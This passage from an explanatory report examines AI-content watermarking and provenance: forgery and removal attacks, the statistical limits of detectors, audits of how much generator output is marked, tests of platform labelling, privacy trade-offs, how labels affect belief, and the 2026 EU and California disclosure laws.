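Forging a watermark has also become easier. Earlier image attacks needed thousands of marked samples, or matching pictures with and without the mark, while *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) describes one that starts from a single marked picture. *Reject and Report* examined a watermark that no one can detect without the key, and found that its detector still accepted up to 46% of one type of forgery. The forgeries it rejected looked like unmarked pictures, so the company running the detector would not have known that anyone was attacking its system. The paper proposes a watermark that would reveal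 such attempts.

*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) offers a defence that works with existing watermarks. The company holds several secret keys and picks one at random for each output. Its detector accepts a mark only if it matches exactly one key. A forger who learns from many samples will tend to blend the patterns of several keys, so the detector should reject the forgery.

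A proven limit on the forger's success holds however many samples the forger collects, provided that each key is equally likely to respond to a forgery and responds independently of the others. With four keys, each responding with probability p, the chance that exactly one responds is 4p(1 − p)³, which is never more than about 42%. Real forgeries may succeed much less often, but the guarantee alone would not satisfy a court. The guarantee also applies only to forgers who cannot tell which outputs share a key.

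Signed metadata resists forgery better as long as the signing keys stay secret. NIST points out that a camera has to store its key internally, where a thief may be able to extract it, and that attackers occasionally break into the authorities that issue certificates.

### Generators that never add a mark

Removing or forging a watermark takes some effort, but a person who runs their own generator can usually avoid adding one. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Separate software usually adds the watermark, either by altering the finished output or by steering the model's choices during generation, and the person who runs the model controls that software. NIST notes that they can switch the watermark off without retraining the model. Even if a developer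 has trained the model to produce marked output, a limited amount of further training may undo this.

The gap also makes failed removal attacks less reassuring for defenders. As Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge, removing a watermark is only worthwhile for an attacker whose own tools are much weaker than the marked model. Anyone else can use their own tools to generate a new, unmarked answer. A secure watermark on the best commercial service therefore denies a forger only the difference in quality between that service and the best unmarked alternative. For a fake receipt or a crude political smear, that difference may matter very little.

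Defenders of marking can fairly reply that most people will use the most convenient service, so if popular services mark their output, the marks will still cover a great deal of content. NIST lists watermarks built into a model's parameters as a subject for research. Until these are hard to remove, a rule that requires marking will constrain companies and law-abiding users much more than fraudsters.

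### Detecting AI content that carries no mark

When a picture or text has no watermark or provenance record, investigators have to look for traces in the content itself, such as statistical regularities, odd textures or characteristic phrasing.

Theory sets a limit on how well they can do. Researchers often score a detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen AI item as more likely to be AI than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* proved that no detector can beat

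AUC = ½ + d − d²/2

where d is the distance between human and AI text, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as in Chakraborty and colleagues' proof. If d is 0.2, the best possible AUC is 0.68, which matches the warning in *Beyond Detection* (2026) that detectors become unreliable below that distance. The limit applies to a single sample, and many samples from one source can still give it away. Nor does the formula reveal what d is for any real chatbot. A model with distinctive habits of phrasing may be far from 0.2.

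Early results were poor for detectors tested on images from generators they had not been trained on. NIST found reported accuracy of 50 to 62% in a 2022 paper and 61 to 70% in a 2023 one, where guessing would score 50% on an even mix of real and generated images. Deliberate attacks make detection harder. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024) tested four leading detectors against five attacks on 1,500 images, and found that a simple defence helped considerably against the strongest attack. NIST planned an image-detection pilot for 2025. Its 2026 programme lists another image challenge as upcoming and one on image watermarks due to start in October.

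Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, report NIST's own results for text, which were much better than the early image figures but very uneven. NIST tested teams' detectors on summaries of news articles, some written by people and some by AI systems. In the third and largest round, one detector reached an AUC of about 0.997 against more than twenty sets of AI summaries. Another scored 0.008 against one generator, meaning it rated nearly all of that generator's summaries as more human than those written by people. Detectors generally improved from round to round.

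Some detectors ranked texts well but gave misleading scores. If a detector scores every AI text 0.02 and every human text 0.01, its AUC is perfect, but a teacher who reads the score as a probability will conclude that people wrote all of the texts.

The pilot provides little evidence about harder cases. It covered only summaries, excluded texts that people and AI had written together, and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now old models, as its baseline generators. The third round included only 180 human summaries, too few to show whether a detector is safe to use on thousands of students, since a 1% false positive rate would mean fewer than two summaries wrongly flagged. NIST had also warned in 2024 that detectors flag English text more often when the writer is not a native speaker.

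### Is 80% detection at 1% false positives enough?

NIST asks this question without answering it, because the answer depends on how a detector is used. For example, a university might check 10,000 essays, 500 of them written by AI. Suppose its detector catches 400 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,500 human essays, which is 95. About 19% of the 495 flagged essays would then be by people, even though the false positive rate is only 1%.

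The share of wrong flags depends heavily on how much AI writing there is to find:

| AI essays among 10,000 | AI essays caught | Human essays wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 99 | 55% |
| 500 | 400 | 95 | 19% |
| 3,000 | 2,400 | 70 | 3% |

A student's risk of being falsely flagged grows with each check. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays and its errors are independent, a student who honestly writes 20 essays has about an 18% chance of at least one false flag. The errors may not be independent, and a student whose style resembles AI writing could be accused repeatedly.

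The example applies to some watermarks as well, since OpenAI's text watermark did almost exactly this well on short psychology passages.

A company cleaning its training data can accept these numbers, since losing 95 human essays would do it almost no harm. A platform might use them to choose posts for human review. A university that punished students based on a flag alone would punish dozens unjustly.

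Watermarks do have one advantage here over detectors for unmarked content. The designer knows how often the pattern appears by chance, so the university could set a much stricter threshold. At the green-list inventors' rate of about three false positives in 100,000, it would expect to flag fewer than one of the 9,500 human essays, but it would miss more of the AI essays.

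## The case that adoption and public understanding are the weak point

Watermarking can fail without anyone attacking it. The generator may not add a watermark, the social network may not check for one, or viewers may misread the label.

DiResta and Willner raised this worry two days after Biden signed the order, in *White House AI Executive Order Takes On Complexity of Content Integrity Issues* (2023). Renée DiResta studied online manipulation at Stanford, and Dave Willner had recently left OpenAI, where he led trust and safety. Both called themselves strong proponents of watermarking, but they thought the order relied too heavily on technical solutions.

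DiResta and Willner expected a long period in which viewers would see AI pictures with and without watermarks, and real photographs with and without certificates. A photograph from an old phone and a fake from an open-source model would both have no mark, and a platform that relied on watermarks during breaking news could make the fake look legitimate. They pointed to the Israel-Hamas war, in which people had already dismissed authentic images of atrocities because an AI detector wrongly flagged them.

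Their main remedy was public education, which the order's provisions on synthetic content left out. They gave no evidence that it would work. One of their suggestions, that citizens be reflexively sceptical of outlandish claims, could also lead people to reject real pictures of atrocities. Their forecast that only some AI content would be marked is easier to test, because researchers have since measured how much of it carries a mark and how much of it platforms label.

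### What the signatories could show on paper

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories of the White House pledges on 30 yes-or-no indicators. They used only documents that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Four indicators covered the pledge on marking:

- robust provenance or watermarking for audio;
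- the same for visual content;
- tools or APIs to check whether a piece of content came from the company's own system;
- work with other companies and standards bodies on a technical framework to help users recognise AI-generated audio and visual content.

The companies averaged 92.2% on these four, their best result on any of the eight commitments. The average across all 30 indicators was 53.3%, according to the results section of the version prepared for a 2025 conference on AI and ethics. Wang and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings gives 54%, and the preprint's abstract gives 53%.

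The 92.2% average overstates how well the companies did. Eight of them made no audio or visual models, so they got perfect scores without having anything to mark. The other eight averaged about 84%. Six of those got full marks, Stability AI missed the indicator for audio, and Apple scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public document. The companies had not promised to publish evidence about marking, so Apple may have done more than its score suggests. A score can also be too high, because a company can describe a watermark that is missing from much of its output. The scorecard is good evidence that most of the relevant signatories had adopted some marking technique by the end of 2024, but it is weak evidence of how consistently they applied it.

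### What image generators actually added

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (also known as *Missing the Mark*), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators. They chose the generators from Google results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. With each one, they made at least two pictures, usually one of a PhD student and one fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata and invisible watermarks, and read the providers' documentation.

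Only 19 of the 50 generators (38%) used a machine-readable mark, and five of those marked only some of their pictures. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models used a mark, compared with 11 of the other 40. The count gives ChatGPT the same weight as an obscure phone app, so the share of all AI pictures that carried a mark was probably well above 38%. But someone who wanted an unmarked picture could still choose from many convenient services.

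Many of the smaller services rent a larger company's model or run a copy of an open one, often without the watermark. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, for example, used an open-source watermarking library with some of their models, but the researchers could not find that watermark in many of the apps built on those models, probably because the app makers had not switched it on.

Visible labels were even rarer. Nine generators (18%) could add one to the image, but five of these let users avoid it through a setting or a paid plan. The other four always added a label, which is why the study's abstract gives a figure of 8%.

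### What platforms did with the marks

In October 2025 reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, checked that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight social platforms. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to see. A single clip cannot show how often each platform fails to label such videos, but the failure of seven out of eight to label this one suggests that the problem was widespread.

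Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger test the same month. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that every platform except Instagram had improved.

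*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test from September 2026 with 17 files from ten generators. Fifteen of the files carried a standard machine-readable signal. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
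| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | about half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The two columns come from different files, so small differences mean little, but Instagram's improvement is probably real. In September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used in March, which would be very unlikely if it labelled only 14% of such files. Progress elsewhere was less steady. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) notes that YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI in March, but in September it did not label the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded.

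Test uploads are an easy case because they come straight from the generator with their marks intact. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected real posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by searching for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump". In 400 of these posts they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning fakes realistic enough for viewers to take as authentic. Only 14 of them (33%) carried a platform label. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The researchers may also have missed the most convincing fakes, since they could count only those they recognised. The finding still matters because deepfakes in the wider sample had a median of 160,000 views.

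One likely reason for the gap between 61% and 33% is that people download and repost content. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test files again, most of the original signals were gone, although the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's checkers detect usually survived. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own label back into the file. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found nine platforms that check for marks attached when the content was made, and many of these platforms may find none on a reposted copy.

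Losses at each step compound. Suppose that generators mark 90% of AI pictures, that platforms label 60% of the marked ones, and that 60% of labels are visible without a click, as Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram. Viewers would then see a label on about 32% of AI pictures. Marking every picture at the source would raise that only to 36%, while visibly labelling every marked picture would raise it to 90%.

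Platforms have reason to be cautious, because a wrong label can damage an honest photographer's reputation. The same study of platform rules found that only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, let people appeal when human work is mislabelled as AI-generated. YouTube now lets creators remove labels applied by its own detection system, but not those based on more reliable signals. This seems a sensible compromise, although it lets a dishonest creator remove a correct label.

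### The cost to privacy

Platforms have usually stripped metadata to save bandwidth and protect their users. A photograph's metadata can reveal when and where someone took it, which could put a person who films soldiers or police at risk. If platforms kept every record intact, as supporters of provenance would like, they would also keep those details.

The 2023 pledge avoided part of this problem by requiring a mark to identify the AI service but not the user. Newer plans would disclose more. In *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), Senator Josh Becker's office promises that people will be able to see where content originated and "in many cases, who created it". From 2028, cameras and other recording devices covered by the state's law are due to add the time and place of a recording.

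The conflict between disclosure and privacy is much greater for real photographs than for AI pictures. A notice that a particular generator made a picture reveals little about anyone. A certificate for a real photograph is more convincing when it discloses more, so a photographer who withholds details for safety may look less trustworthy than one who has nothing to fear. Standards could let people remove personal details without invalidating the rest of the record, but viewers would then have to understand that missing details are not a sign of fraud.

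### What labels do to belief

Experiments suggest that viewers often misunderstand provenance records. Feng and colleagues found in 2023 that incomplete records could lower people's trust in honest media. Platforms and editing programs routinely damage these records, so a newspaper that signs its photographs could sometimes be trusted less than one that doesn't.

Labels on AI content tell people how it was made, but they also affect whether people believe it, even though an AI-written article can be accurate. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a large, nationally representative sample of British adults, in which labelling content as AI-generated made people think it less accurate. The labels had only limited effects on people's interest in the content, their support for its arguments and their worry about misinformation in general.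 That is reassuring for anyone who fears that labels will make people distrust everything, but the experiment could not show the effects of seeing labels for years.

Other experiments found a penalty for disclosing AI use. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 of them, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosure reduced trust whether or not people already suspected that AI was involved. In another experiment, 565 people rated identical paintings lower when told that AI had made them. Lower trust is the purpose of a label on a fabricated picture of an explosion, but a label on an accurate summary of a council meeting makes readers less likely to believe something true.

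Labels can also fail to undo the effect of a fake. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Clark and Lewandowsky that found deepfake videos continued to influence viewers despite warnings. They also cite evidence that labelling some AI content can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content without a label.

Some of that shift is reasonable. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-generated, and the platform labels a third of them and no real ones. Of the 900 unlabelled pictures, 200 are still AI-generated, so the chance that an unlabelled picture is fake falls from 30% to 22%. Viewers should become slightly less suspicious of unlabelled pictures, but those who take a missing label as proof of authenticity would be wrong more than a fifth of the time. If the platform labelled 90% of the AI pictures, the chance would drop to about 4%, and the far fewer fakes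 left unlabelled would each be more believable.

This supports DiResta and Willner's warning about a world where only some content is marked. But it also suggests that more complete labelling would help, provided platforms explain what a missing label means.

The penalty for disclosure gives creators a reason not to label AI content, since some studies have found that labelled posts also attract less engagement. Platforms still depend on creators to disclose it. In the 2026 audit, creators had added about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok.

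### Whether legal duties work better than pledges

David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law on marking AI content, told Indicator its March results confirmed that these companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Harris has a stake in that view, but two laws have made it testable since August 2026.

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on all output, including text. Anyone who uses AI to make deepfakes must visibly disclose it. The rules took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

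The visible disclosure rule exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, so the man who made the picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket for fun would probably not have had to label it. The Act doesn't require the social network to label it either. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists labelling as one way for very large platforms to reduce risks to society, but lets them choose their methods.

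The central requirement of the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), which covers images, video and audio, is a free tool that lets anyone check whether content came from a company's own AI system. Companies must also build provenance information into what their systems produce. The law took effect at the start of August 2026 and at first covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. The state removed that threshold on 30 September with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

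From 1 January 2027, large platforms must let users directly inspect the provenance information in AI content, according to Becker's office. This requirement addresses the stage where audits have found the largest losses. State authorities can seek civil penalties, but Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that private individuals cannot sue under the law.

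Early compliance was poor. In August 2026 Indicator and the human-rights group WITNESS looked at 13 companies that appeared to exceed California's original threshold. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven had no dedicated public detector, apparently in breach of the law. Of the other six companies' detectors, only one recognised every image from its own company's generator. These tests took place within weeks of the start date, and Google has since opened its detector to everyone, so compliance has probably improved. The EU's grace period ended only on 2 December 2026, too recently to judge whether existing systems comply.

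Some evidence suggests that the laws changed what companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their text watermarks only as the EU rules took effect, and Indicator found that some companies publicly committed to watermarking only after the two laws started to apply. But most platforms improved their labelling between October 2025 and March 2026, when neither law was in force. They may have been preparing for the new rules or responding to bad publicity.

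### Whether the pledges prepared the way

Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that it came first and gave legislators something to build on. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first pledges, quotes an Amazon vice-president who called the pledges a foundation for work with governments around the world. Several other people told Transformer that pledges were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers try out ideas. The same article reports that companies' adherence to the commitments as a whole was patchy.

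The case for technical standards is strong. Companies had been developing Content Credentials since 2021, so legislators did not have to invent a format. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, a June 2026 draft of California's amendments defined provenance data by its compatibility with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. Without such specifications, legislators would have found it much harder to write a duty to preserve or display provenance information.

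The evidence that the pledges led to the laws is weaker. The free checking tool in California's law closely resembles the ones companies promised in 2023, a year before the law passed. This makes some influence likely but does not prove it. California's law then helped shape the EU's code of practice on marking, according to the academics who chaired the group that wrote the code. Washington had less influence on the AI Act itself, since the European Commission proposed a duty to disclose deepfakes in 2021, two years before any company signed a pledge at the White House.
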